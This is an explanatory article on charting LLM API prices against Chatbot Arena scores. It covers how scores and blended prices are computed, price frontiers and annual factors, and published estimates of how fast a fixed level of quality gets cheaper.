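# Falling API Prices at a Fixed Chatbot Arena Score

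## How a chart of price against Arena score works

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sell developers access through an application programming interface, or API, and charge by the amount of text that goes in and comes out. Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford and UC San Diego opened in the spring of 2023, ranks these models by asking the public which answers they prefer. The site first carried the name of its founding group, LMSYS, then became LMArena and, in 2026, Arena. Since 2024 commentators, and later Arena itself, have charted models with price on one axis and Arena score on the other. The cheap edge of such a chart shows the lowest price for a given score, and the movement of that edge over time is a measure of how fast a fixed level of quality gets cheaper.

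Published estimates of the price decline range from about 7 times cheaper per year to about 1,000 times. Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and periods, but much of it comes from the chart maker's choices about which scores to use, what date to take them from, and which price to plot.

### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types any question, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor votes for one of them, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and can keep chatting first if undecided. The site reveals the names after the vote. According to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site asks for comparisons instead of ratings out of ten because a large crowd of strangers will not rate answers by the same standard, but each of them can pick the better of two answers. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some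 240,000 votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9.2 million votes.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns these votes into scores. It gives every language model a single number for its strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two such numbers. On the chess-style scale that the launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), adopted, a model that leads its rival by *d* points has an expected win rate of

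1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When two models have the same score, the formula gives a win rate of 50%. For a gap of 60 points, 10^(−0.15) is about 0.71, so the higher-ranked model's win rate is 1/1.71, or about 59%. For 350 points, 10^(−0.875) is about 0.13, and the win rate is about 88%. Sixty points is roughly the gap in November 2026 between the top model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 1,466, so voters would prefer MiMo-V2.5-Pro's answer about four times in ten.

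At first LMSYS updated the scores after each vote using the Elo system, which chess federations also use and which gives recent games more weight. In December 2023, LMSYS's post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced that the scores would instead be calculated from all the votes together, regardless of their order. The new method finds the set of scores that makes those votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. It assumes that a model stays the same over time, so LMSYS also separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously lumped together. The original, GPT-4-0314, scored 1,201, and its June 2023 successor, GPT-4-0613, scored 1,152. Price studies often use the original GPT-4 as their *threshold model*, the model whose score cheaper ones have to match. Using the June version instead would lower the threshold by 49 points and let more cheap models qualify.

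### Style control

Voters tend to favour long answers with plenty of headings and bullet points, whether or not the content is better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced a correction called *style control*. For each pair of answers, it adds the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists to the score calculation. It divides each difference by the total for the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The calculation then estimates how much each feature sways votes in general, and a model's score keeps only the strength that these features do not explain. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031.

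Style control moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Both models that fell are small versions of larger ones, and small versions tend to sit on the cheap edge of a price chart. Style control can therefore change which model counts as the cheapest at a given score, even when prices stay the same.

LMSYS acknowledged that the style correction may attribute some real quality to style. For example, working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

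Style control began as an option but had become the default by 26 August 2025, when, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena made an exception for its search ranking and returned it to the ordinary method. Charts from 2024 and 2026 may therefore use different kinds of score under the same name.

### Why old scores move

A model that hasn't changed since 2023 can still gain or lose a hundred points. One reason is that whenever Arena changes its method, it re-estimates the scores of all models, including those that left the site long ago. In July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which discards around 10% of votes, and revised how it gives more weight to rare pairings. In September 2025 it dropped the votes of users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026 it started to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into battles,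 and added corrections for two biases it had found in them.

The other reason is that votes determine only the gaps between models' scores. Adding 100 points to every score leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, as Chiang and colleagues note, so they set one model's strength to zero. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* multiplies the results by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the familiar chess range, a step it describes as "purely cosmetic". Any published ranking needs an anchor, and changing the anchor shifts every score. When the operators released their ranking code, LMArena's *Arena-Rank* showed a fit to one public set of votes in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,124. On the site, the same model ranks above others that score about 1,380.

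Two old models show how large these movements can be. Meta's LLaMA-13B fell from 932 points in the first ranking of May 2023 to 826 seven weeks later, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). GPT-4-0314 had 1,201 points in December 2023 and has 1,186 in a price table by the research institute Epoch AI that runs to February 2025. By 18 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked it 302nd, between models with about 1,305 and 1,280 points, so its score was roughly 100 points above Epoch AI's figure. It is not possible to tell from the rankings alone how much of that rise comes from the anchor and how much from style control or new votes.

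Scores from different dates cannot go on one price chart. Suppose someone takes 1,186, GPT-4's score on another date, and looks for the cheapest model with at least that score in the November 2026 ranking. A model with exactly 1,186 points would count as GPT-4's equal, although GPT-4 is about 100 points ahead of it in that ranking and would beat it 64% of the time. The price would appear to fall more steeply than it did. The usual remedy is to take every score from a single ranking and only the release dates from the past, as dodiesworld's interactive chart *The LLM Pareto Frontier* does.

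### Tokens and blended prices

Providers measure text in *tokens*, fragments that average somewhat less than an English word, and quote prices in dollars per million tokens. They charge one price for input (the prompt and any documents sent with it) and a higher one for output (the answer). Charts plot each model at a single price, so most use a *blended price*, a weighted average of the two.

The choice of weights can change the blended price considerably. The first GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Its blended price is (3 × 30 + 60) / 4 = $37.50 if input counts three times as much as output, and (30 + 3 × 60) / 4 = $52.50 if the weights are reversed. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4 at $37.50, which fits the first weighting.

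Arena heads its price column "Blended price $/M (3:1)" without specifying whether input or output gets the weight of three. On the dodiesworld chart, "3:1" means 75% input, but Arena appears to mean 75% output. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 for input and $25 for output, and Arena lists a blended price of $20. Weighting output three to one gives $20, while weighting input three to one gives $10. Arena's November 2026 figure of $8 for Gemini 4 Carbon is weaker evidence because it fits both weightings. Google then charged $2 for input and $10 for output, according to a price list that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, and those prices give $8 with output weighted three to one. But Google had also announced prices of $4 and $20 from 1 December, which give $8 with input weighted three to one.

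Each weighting suits a different use. In the votes that Chiang and colleagues analysed, the average prompt had 95 tokens and the average answer 269, a ratio of about one to three, so a weighting towards output suits the chats Arena collects. A firm that gives a model long contracts and gets back a paragraph uses far more input than output, so a weighting towards input suits it better. Some charts plot only the input price, on the grounds that input tokens usually make up most of the cost.

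The choice changes the measured fall. Here is the first GPT-4 next to Gemini 4 Carbon at its November 2026 prices, a comparison of price lists only, since the newer model is also far better:

| Price per million tokens | GPT-4 (2023) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Nov 2026) | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | $30.00 | $2.00 | 15 |
| Input weighted three to one | $37.50 | $4.00 | 9.4 |
| Output weighted three to one | $52.50 | $8.00 | 6.6 |

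Google's output price is five times its input price, whereas OpenAI's was only twice its input price, so the fall appears larger the more weight a chart gives to input prices. Mixing the conventions is worse than using either one, because dividing Epoch AI's $37.50 for the old model by Arena's $8 for the new one gives a factor of 4.7, which is lower than any consistent method produces.

Blended prices don't account for how many tokens a model uses to answer. A model with a lower price per token can cost more per question if its answers are long enough, which is why Arena has since switched its own chart to cost per task.

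### The price frontier

A buyer who cares only about score and price can ignore most models, because for each of them some other model is cheaper and scores at least as high. The remaining models form the *price frontier*, an example of what economists call a Pareto frontier. Five invented models, A to E, illustrate this, and a sixth, F, comes out six months later.

| Model | Arena score | Blended price | On the frontier at first | On the frontier after F |
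|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | $10.00 | yes | yes |
| B | 1,350 | $4.00 | yes | no |
| C | 1,300 | $2.00 | yes | no |
| D | 1,280 | $3.00 | no | no |
| E | 1,200 | $0.40 | yes | yes |
| F | 1,360 | $0.50 | – | yes |

D is never on the frontier, because C is cheaper and scores higher. The *price at a fixed score* is the lowest price of any model that reaches that score. At 1,300 it starts at $2.00, the price of C. At 1,250 it is also $2.00, because no model cheaper than C scores that high. The frontier has steps because buyers can choose only from models that exist.

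Then F comes out and pushes B and C off the frontier. The price at 1,300 falls fourfold, from $2.00 to $0.50, and the price at 1,350 falls eightfold, from $4.00 to $0.50. The prices at 1,200 and 1,400 don't change. The same release therefore produces three different rates of decline, and the one that makes the headline depends on which score the author chose to hold fixed.

The staircase is also sensitive to noise in the scores. Arena prints a margin of error beside each score, and its ranking rules treat two models as tied if the ranges of ranks they could plausibly hold overlap. A frontier compares only the point estimates, so a model that scored a few points too high by luck can displace one that did not. On 18 November 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was on Arena's own frontier with 1,498 points, one more than Google's cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash. Four days later, Gemini had gained a point and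 Muse Spark was no longer on the frontier. Noise also affects studies that track the cheapest model above a score threshold. It tends to make the price decline look faster, because a cheap model that passes the threshold by luck lowers the measured price, while one that misses it by bad luck leaves the price unchanged.

### The annual factor

To compare falls over different periods, analysts convert them into an *annual factor*, the number of times cheaper something becomes per year:

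annual factor = (old price / new price)^(1/years)

At a score of 1,300 the invented price fell fourfold in half a year, so the annual factor is 4^(1/0.5) = 4², or 16. At 1,350 it is 8², or 64. Some authors instead give the time a tenfold fall takes, which in months is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual factor. A factor of 16 means a tenfold fall about every 10 months, and a factor of 64 means one about every six and a half. The range of published estimates looks narrower in these units, because 7 times a year is a tenfold fall every 14 months and 1,000 times a year is one every 4 months.

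The exponent grows as the period shrinks, so annualised figures from short periods can be misleading. If F had appeared one month after C, the same fourfold drop would annualise to a factor of 4^12, or nearly 17 million. If the drop were measured over a full year with no further release in between, the factor would be 4.

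## The charts of Latent Space and other commentators

In a July 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast, *The Winds of AI Winter*, Shawn Wang said the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year. Wang, an engineer and writer known as swyx, hosts the podcast with the investor Alessio Fanelli. He had earlier put the rate at tenfold every twelve months, because GPT-3 had taken about a year to become ten times cheaper.

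Wang based the new figure on two charts. The first showed the price frontier of March and April 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku offered the most intelligence for the money. He drew the second two days before the recording, and by then the whole frontier had moved. He was struck by how narrow the band of models was, with "the whole industry" moving the same way. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an August 2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits Wang with tracking prices against Arena's ratings, his measure of intelligence.

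Wang also half-jokingly urged founders to burn their investors' money on products that lose money today and wait for them to become profitable as prices fall. His advice depends on prices actually falling tenfold every four months.

### What moved the frontier in 2024

A few weeks later, Wang's newsletter, AI News, published the numbers behind such a chart. *Too Cheap To Meter* (2024) listed six models with recent price cuts, along with their Arena scores and prices, though for most models it gave only the input price. The last column below applies the frontier rule to these six models alone.

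| Model | Arena score | Input price per million tokens | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,286 | $2.50 | yes |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,277 | $0.15 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,264 | $2.70 | no |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1,249 | $3.00 | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,228 | $0.075 | yes |
| DeepSeek V2 | 1,213 | $0.14 | no |

DeepSeek V2 is not on the frontier at its ordinary price, but it would be the cheapest of the six models and on the frontier at the $0.014 that DeepSeek charged for text it had already processed and stored.

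AI News concluded that the frontier had moved by "another order of magnitude in another quarter", a faster pace than Wang's four months. Price cuts on individual models were much smaller, with GPT-4o, Llama, Mistral Large and Gemini Flash becoming about two to three times cheaper. The large drop came from a new model, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had released on 18 July, a few days before Wang drew his second chart. Its input price was 67 times lower than that of GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's flagship of November 2023. It scored only nine points less than GPT-4o, so almost every more expensive model had become hard to justify.

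On the podcast, Fanelli asked whether the next generation of smarter, more expensive models would push the frontier back. He also wondered whether prices seemed to fall so fast only because few new top models were coming out. Wang said he was stumped, but eventually answered that the laboratories would pursue efficiency whatever their largest models cost. He added that large models help with this, because a laboratory can train a small model on a large one's output, a technique called distillation. He pointed to Meta's Llama 3.1, whose smallest version had improved the most over its predecessor.

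Fanelli's first question has a simpler answer. A better and more expensive model adds a step at the top of the frontier and leaves the lower steps where they were. The price at a fixed score can rise only if a provider raises the price of a cheap model or withdraws it, as Mistral was then doing with some of its older models. A new generation can still raise the bill of a customer who upgrades. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reported that running Artificial Analysis' tests on Google's new model cost over five times as much as running them on Gemini 3 Flash, and that the new model scored nine points higher on the Artificial Analysis index. Customers satisfied with Gemini 3 Flash's score could keep paying its price for as long as Google offered it.

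### Testing the four-month claim

Epoch AI's price table makes it possible to check Wang's rate against blended prices. It gives the cheapest model at or above several Arena scores, and two of those levels cover the right period:

| Score held fixed | Starting price | Later price | Times cheaper | Time per tenfold fall | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's | $15.00 (November 2023) | $0.26 (July 2024) | 58 | 4.8 months | about 330 |
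| GPT-4o's | $7.50 (May 2024) | $0.18 (February 2025) | 42 | 5.4 months | about 160 |

Measured in months per tenfold fall, Wang was close, though both annual factors are far below his 1,000.

Both pairs overstate how fast prices fell, though, because each starts on the day an expensive flagship came out and ends on the day a small, cheap model matched it. For GPT-4 Turbo's level, the price next fell in September 2024, when a new version of Gemini 1.5 Flash halved it to $0.13, and no cheaper model had reached that score by February 2025. Measured to February, the price had fallen 115-fold in fifteen months, or tenfold every 7.3 months. Including those seven extra months lowers the annual decline from about 330-fold to about 44-fold.

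Prices also fell at different rates across the band. At the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, the lowest price fell fivefold over roughly the interval between Wang's two charts, from $0.50 for Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024 to $0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B in late July. At GPT-4 Turbo's score, it fell 58-fold over the same interval, because no cheaper model had matched GPT-4 Turbo by April. Wang's tenfold figure lies between the two and may be a fair summary of what he saw, but it doesn't match the fall at either score.

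If prices had kept falling tenfold every four months, as claimed, the July 2024 price of $0.26 per million tokens would have dropped to about $0.0003 by July 2025, and a dollar would have bought nearly four billion tokens. The trend implied a price of about $0.006 by February 2025, but the actual price was more than twenty times that.

That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the slower rate that Wang had abandoned. In an essay that Willison quoted on his blog, Altman wrote that a given level of AI gets about ten times cheaper every twelve months. His example was the price per token, which he said fell 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But on Epoch AI's blended prices, GPT-4o at launch was only five times cheaper than GPT-4. GPT-4o mini was about 140 times cheaper, so Altman probably meant that model. A 150-fold drop in sixteen months is also much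 faster than tenfold a year.

### Anand's estimate and the input price

The data scientist Anand S keeps a similar chart, LLM Pricing, which plots Arena scores against the cost of about a million input tokens, roughly the length of the seven Harry Potter books. It ignores output prices. Anand writes that the intelligence of a third-year college student cost $10 per million tokens in November 2023. By April 2025, Google's Gemma 2 provided it for 2 cents, a 500-fold drop. Over those seventeen months, the price fell by a factor of about 80 per year, or tenfold about every six months.

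The date and price of his starting point match GPT-4 Turbo. If that is the model he had in mind, most of the 500-fold fall had happened by the time Wang drew his second chart. The price fell from $10 to GPT-4o mini's $0.15, a factor of 67, in about eight months. It then fell to $0.02, a factor of 7.5, in the next nine months, which is an annual factor of about 15. At Wang's rate, the input price would have fallen to less than a tenth of a cent by April 2025, not 2 cents.

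Even the 2 cents may be generous. Epoch AI's table lists the larger Gemma 2 model at $0.26 in June 2024, when the cheapest model it lists at GPT-4 Turbo's Arena score cost $2.19. Gemma 2 would have been the cheapest if it had reached that score in Epoch AI's data. So either it fell short of Anand's college-student level, or that level is lower than GPT-4 Turbo's.

Anand's chart also omits output prices, which fell less than input prices. They dropped 50-fold between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, from $30 to $0.60 per million tokens. The omission matters more for his second example. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 offered what he calls college-graduate intelligence at $15 per million input tokens, and by early 2026 GLM 4.7 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, offered it for $0.05. But o1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and providers bill that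 working as output. The 300-fold fall in input prices therefore leaves out most of what many users of such models pay for.

### Latent Space's later figures

In July 2026, two years after the podcast, *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* in Wang's newsletter, AI News, cited the chart as evidence that GPT-4-level intelligence had become 1,000 times cheaper over 18 months at a constant Arena score. That is a tenfold drop every six months, or 100-fold a year, whereas the podcast had implied 1,000-fold a year. In Epoch AI's table, the price at the original GPT-4's score fell from $37.50 to $0.07 in just under nineteen months, about half the 1,000-fold drop the newsletter reported.

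The same issue also reported a faster price decline. OpenAI had cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. At its highest setting, Luna scored 51 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The flagship GPT-5.4 had earned the same score in March at $2.50 and $15. Input and output prices both fell by a factor of 12.5, so the result is the same however they are weighted. AI News annualised the decline to a factor of about 2,000.

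This figure depends almost entirely on the day it was calculated. An 80% cut to $0.20 means Luna had cost $1.00 until then, or 40% of GPT-5.4's price. The same arithmetic a day earlier would have given an annual factor of about 16. AI News itself also advised readers to discount the new rate, but because developers train their models towards public benchmarks, which inflates scores, while Arena's votes are harder to train for directly.

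### Google and OpenAI contest the frontier

By 2025 the companies on the chart were following it too. Google cited Arena scores when it announced Gemini 2.5 Flash in April, and AI News' *Gemini 2.5 Flash completes the total domination of the Pareto Frontier* (2025) reports that senior Google figures Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis had already quoted the newsletter's "Price-Elo chart". Anand also concluded from his chart that the best model by Arena score at any price and any quality was now a Gemini. He added that OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, all released that same week, had no Arena scores yet, so Google's lead at every price was partly due to timing.

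Google had apparently set the price of 2.5 Flash to fall exactly on the line between its cheaper 2.0 Flash and its more expensive 2.5 Pro. AI News took this as a sign that the chart predicted prices well, but it could equally mean that the chart had begun to influence them. If companies set prices to fit the line, their models will fall on it whatever they cost to run, and the companies will have partly created the narrow band that impressed Wang. In 2024, Fanelli had suggested that prices were also under pressure because customers weren't making much money from the models, which left providers with little power to keep prices up.

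Google's lead ended in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Latent Space's *GPT-5's Router* said that OpenAI now dominated "the intelligence per dollar frontier" for the first time, and that Gemini had led there for three months. The article credited routing, in which the system sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a model that reasons at length. Routing can save money in ChatGPT, but developers who use the API choose the version of GPT-5 themselves and pay that version's price. OpenAI's pricing of each version is therefore what moved it to the front on a chart of API prices.

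The companies leading the frontier have since changed again. In 2026 Anand found that Claude was doing well at the expensive end and Gemini in the middle. OpenAI's models still covered the widest range of prices but did not lead any part of the frontier.

### The smiling curve

Artificial Analysis, which George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith founded as a side project in 2023, measures the same decline without Arena. It runs every model through its own set of tests, groups the models into bands by score and records what the tests cost in each band. Its figures therefore reflect both the price per token and the number of tokens a model uses. Cameron (2025) said in *Trends Across the AI Frontier* that GPT-4-level intelligence had become over 100 times cheaper since mid-2023.

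In January 2026, Hill-Smith told Wang in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that the fall in price since GPT-4's launch was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold, with Amazon's very cheap Nova models accounting for the upper end. GPT-4 was then almost three years old, so the range works out to roughly 5-fold to 11-fold a year. The upper end is close to the tenfold a year that Wang had started from before he drew his charts. Hill-Smith added that prices had fallen faster at each new level of intelligence than at the one before, which is consistent with the steeper fall that Wang saw for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.

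He and Cameron plot this decline as the left half of a "smiling curve". The right half rises because the most demanding work costs more than ever. Companies want the largest models for it, those models reason at length before answering, and agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) call them repeatedly. Cameron said in 2025 that putting OpenAI's o3 through the tests cost almost $2,000, over 500 times as much as the small GPT-4.1 nano. Wang knew of a startup spending $5,000 per employee on coding agents. Hill-Smith expected both halves of the curve to continue, probably for another factor of ten each.

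## Arena's own price frontier, and its move to cost per task

Arena began listing each model's input and output price per million tokens on its leaderboards in the spring of 2026, as it announced in its roundup *March 2026* (2026). By 14 May, Arena (2026) also had a price frontier, at least for coding questions, which it ranks separately. That frontier ran from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, with 1,563 points at $20, down to Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 1,251 points at $0.04. These were blended prices, which already weighted output three times as heavily as input.

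OpenAI's GPT-5.4, at $11.88, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, at $3.65, both had 1,527 points. A model doesn't belong on a frontier if a cheaper one has the same score, so GPT-5.4 was presumably ahead by a fraction of a point lost in rounding.

### Seven times a year since GPT-4

On 21 May 2026, Arena posted a summary of how its frontier had moved since 2023. The last column of the table below converts the two price changes into annual factors, using the 3.2 years between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the post.

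| Measure | 2023 | May 2026 | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of GPT-4-level quality | about $50 | about $0.10 | 7 |
| Price of the top models | about $50 | about $20 | 1.3 |
| Best score for under $0.20 | about 1,000 | about 1,440 | – |
| Gap between that score and the leader's | about 350 points | about 60 points | – |

Arena's 500-fold fall took 3.2 years, an average of about 7-fold a year (500^(1/3.2) ≈ 7), while the 1,000-fold falls that Latent Space reported took much less time. Arena's fall was also uneven. By Epoch AI's figures, nearly all of the fall at GPT-4's level had happened by late 2024, and it had certainly slowed by 2026. At 7-fold a year, May's price of $0.10 would have fallen to about $0.05 by late September, but the cheapest model at GPT-4's level on Arena's September frontier, IBM's Granite 4.1 8B, cost $0.09.

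The price of the top model shows little trend. Arena's $20 figure matches the price of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the leaders that spring. Less than three weeks after the post, Arena added Claude Fable 5, which has a blended price of $40. In November the leader was Gemini 4 Carbon at $8, though Google plans to double that to $16 on 1 December. Measured by the top model alone, the price decline since GPT-4 was a factor of 2.5 in May, about 1.3 in September and more than 6 in November.

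### The price of the last few points

These are the main steps of the frontier that Arena showed on 20 September 2026:

| Model | Arena score | Blended price | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,506 | $40.00 | closed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,505 | $20.00 | closed |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (xHigh) | 1,500 | $3.50 | closed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,493 | $3.00 | closed |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1,475 | $0.21 | open |
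| Qwen3 30B A3B | 1,382 | $0.16 | open |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,342 | $0.12 | open |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,306 | $0.09 | open |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,274 | $0.07 | open |

From Mistral Small, at the bottom of the table, to GLM-5.3-Flash, the price triples and the score rises by 201 points, which means voters would prefer GLM's answer about 76% of the time. From GLM to Claude Fable 5, the price rises 190-fold for another 31 points, and voters would prefer Fable's answer about 54% of the time. Moving from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 doubles the price for one point, or about one extra win in 700 votes.

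The price jumps where open-weight models end and closed models begin. Any company with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete and their prices stay near the cost of running it. Anthropic, Meta and Google set the prices of their own closed models, and also sell them for work that Arena's text votes barely measure. Arena's text ranking measures which model is best at "everyday chat", and a firm paying $40 per million tokens for Fable 5 probably wants it for something harder.

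Other tests show a similar curve. *3DCodeBench* (2026) asked models to write programs that build 3D objects and had people vote on the results. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored within 44 points of the best model at about an eighth of the cost per query. On the circuit-design questions of *Razavi-Bench* (2026), 150 answers cost under $3 at a score of about 88% and about $8 at 95%, and the final 3.5 percentage points cost another $20.

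The curve is so steep near the top that a small change in the chosen score can change the price greatly. In September, 1,475 points cost $0.21 and 1,476 points cost $3, about 14 times as much. Arena's measure of the best score for under $0.20 is similarly sensitive to its price limit. Arena's May post put that score at about 1,440, but the September frontier gives only 1,382, because GLM-5.3-Flash cost one cent too much to qualify. The May figure may refer to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had 1,436 points in November. But the coding frontier of 14 May listed that model's reasoning version at $0.22, so whether it qualifies depends on two or three cents.

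### From tokens to tasks

By 18 November 2026 Arena had replaced the blended price on its text chart with the median cost per task. The ranking beside the chart still listed both, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Model | Arena score | Blended price | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,526 | $8.00 | $0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,521 | $8.00 | $0.03 |
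| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,511 | $16.00 | $0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,504 | $40.00 | $0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 | $20.00 | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 | $40.00 | $0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,497 | $3.00 | $0.01 |

Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same price per token, but a median task costs more than three times as much on Fable 5.1. The words in brackets are settings for how long a model reasons before it answers. Fable 5.1 ran at the highest setting but scored two points lower than Fable 5. Muse Wonder costs less than Claude Opus 4.6 per token but more per task.

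The change of axis also alters which models are on the frontier. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon cost the same per token and Carbon scores higher, so Argon would have been off the frontier on the old chart. Argon is on the new frontier because its tasks cost less. Willison had wondered why Google was selling two models at the same price, and quoted the company's explanation that Argon uses fewer tokens per turn. In *Razavi-Bench*, Carbon wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Argon.

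According to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena had introduced the measure on 17 August for Agent Arena, a separate ranking in which models carry out longer jobs such as building a website or writing a report. Arena explained that people use agents to get tasks done, so the price of a task describes their spending better than the price of a token. A task ends when the user has what they wanted and moves on to something else. In Arena's example, a user asks an agent to rearrange a piece of sheet music for the violin, and the four turns they take to reach the final version count as one task.

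Arena calculates cost per task from at most the first three tasks of a session. A model processes the whole conversation again at every turn, so later tasks cost more regardless of its efficiency. Users also stay longer with models they like, so an average over all tasks would have made the best models look expensive for that reason alone. Readers can choose to see the median, 25th percentile or 95th percentile cost. A median agent task is something like building a simple front end for a website, while an expensive one might be building a mobile app, which takes several hours of work.

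Arena wrote this definition for agents. The text chart uses the same label and presumably the same method, but its tasks are much smaller, and its top model costs 5 cents per task. On the agent frontier in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks*, the top model, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting, costs $6.17 per task. GPT-6 Astra is second at $4.12, and GPT-6.1 Sol ranks close behind it at $0.75. OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna appears three times, at 8 cents, 2 cents and 1 cent, depending on the user's choice of reasoning effort, which a chart of token prices can't show.

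### What the new chart leaves out

Of the 422 models in the November ranking, 315 are missing from the chart because Arena has "insufficient cost data" for them. The missing models include the original GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on which most claims about falling prices rest. For its agent chart, Arena calculates medians from the last 14 days of use, so a model that nobody has used on the site in that time has no cost to report. If the text chart works the same way, that would explain the missing models, and the chart can show only recent costs for models still in use.

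Six of the twelve models on September's frontier, including Qwen3 30B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 24B, have no cost data in November. As a result, November's cost-per-task frontier has no model between DeepSeek V4 Flash at 1,436 points and Granite 4.1 8B at 1,305, the range just above GPT-4's level.

Rounding hides most of the price differences at the cheap end of the frontier. Eight of its eleven models are listed at $0.01, although their scores run from 1,305 to 1,497. Arena's labels imply that their prices differ widely, since it describes MiMo-V2.6-Pro as a tenth of the price and DeepSeek V4 Flash as a hundredth. If the comparison is with Gemini 4 Carbon, DeepSeek's median task would cost a twentieth of a cent.

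Arena has released the full history of its published leaderboards as a public dataset, so old scores are easy to get. A history of cost per task would also need to know how many tokens the old models used. For GPT-4, a rough guess from Chiang and colleagues' average prompt of 95 tokens and average answer of 269 comes to

95 × $30/1,000,000 + 269 × $60/1,000,000 ≈ $0.019

or about 2 cents per exchange. Gemini 4 Carbon is 6.6 times cheaper than GPT-4 per token by Arena's blend, yet its median task costs about 5 cents. The comparison is loose, since a task can take several exchanges and the averages cover every model on the site at the time. Still, it suggests that a question to the best available model cost no less in November 2026 than in 2023.

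### The cost of running a whole benchmark

Researchers who test models on fixed sets of questions can avoid the problem of missing token counts, because they know how many tokens each model used. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) built a price history this way. It took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, from April 2024 to October 2025, and used the cheapest provider of each model. Epoch AI supplied the scores and token counts for three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). Multiplying tokens by prices gave the cost of each complete run. The study had 138 prices from 93 models for GPQA-Diamond, but only 21 prices from 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

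They then fitted an equation to each benchmark:

ln(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The coefficient β₂ measures how fast cost changes at a fixed score. With time in years, the annual factor is e^(−β₂). The logit of a score *s* is ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts for nearly four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. For their main estimate, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The remaining models are close to a price frontier, but the equation is a smooth trend fitted through them, not the price of the cheapest model at each date.

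For models on the frontier, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. When all models were included, the decline was little more than half as fast. On SWE-bench Verified, there was too little data to establish that the cost fell at all.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate better technology from price competition. They repeated the estimate using only open-weight models, because they argue that competition keeps hosts from charging much more than their hardware costs. They then divided the result by the fall in hardware prices. This left a price decline of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

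Among models grouped by GPQA-Diamond score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. Arena's frontier looks similar at the cheap end, where the price of GPT-4-level quality has barely moved for some time. Arena's 7-fold average lies within the 5-to-10-fold range, but this overlap is weak evidence for either figure. Arena's average covers token prices at one modest level of quality since 2023, with most of the fall coming early, while the 5-to-10-fold range covers the cost of complete runs at many levels over a year and a half.

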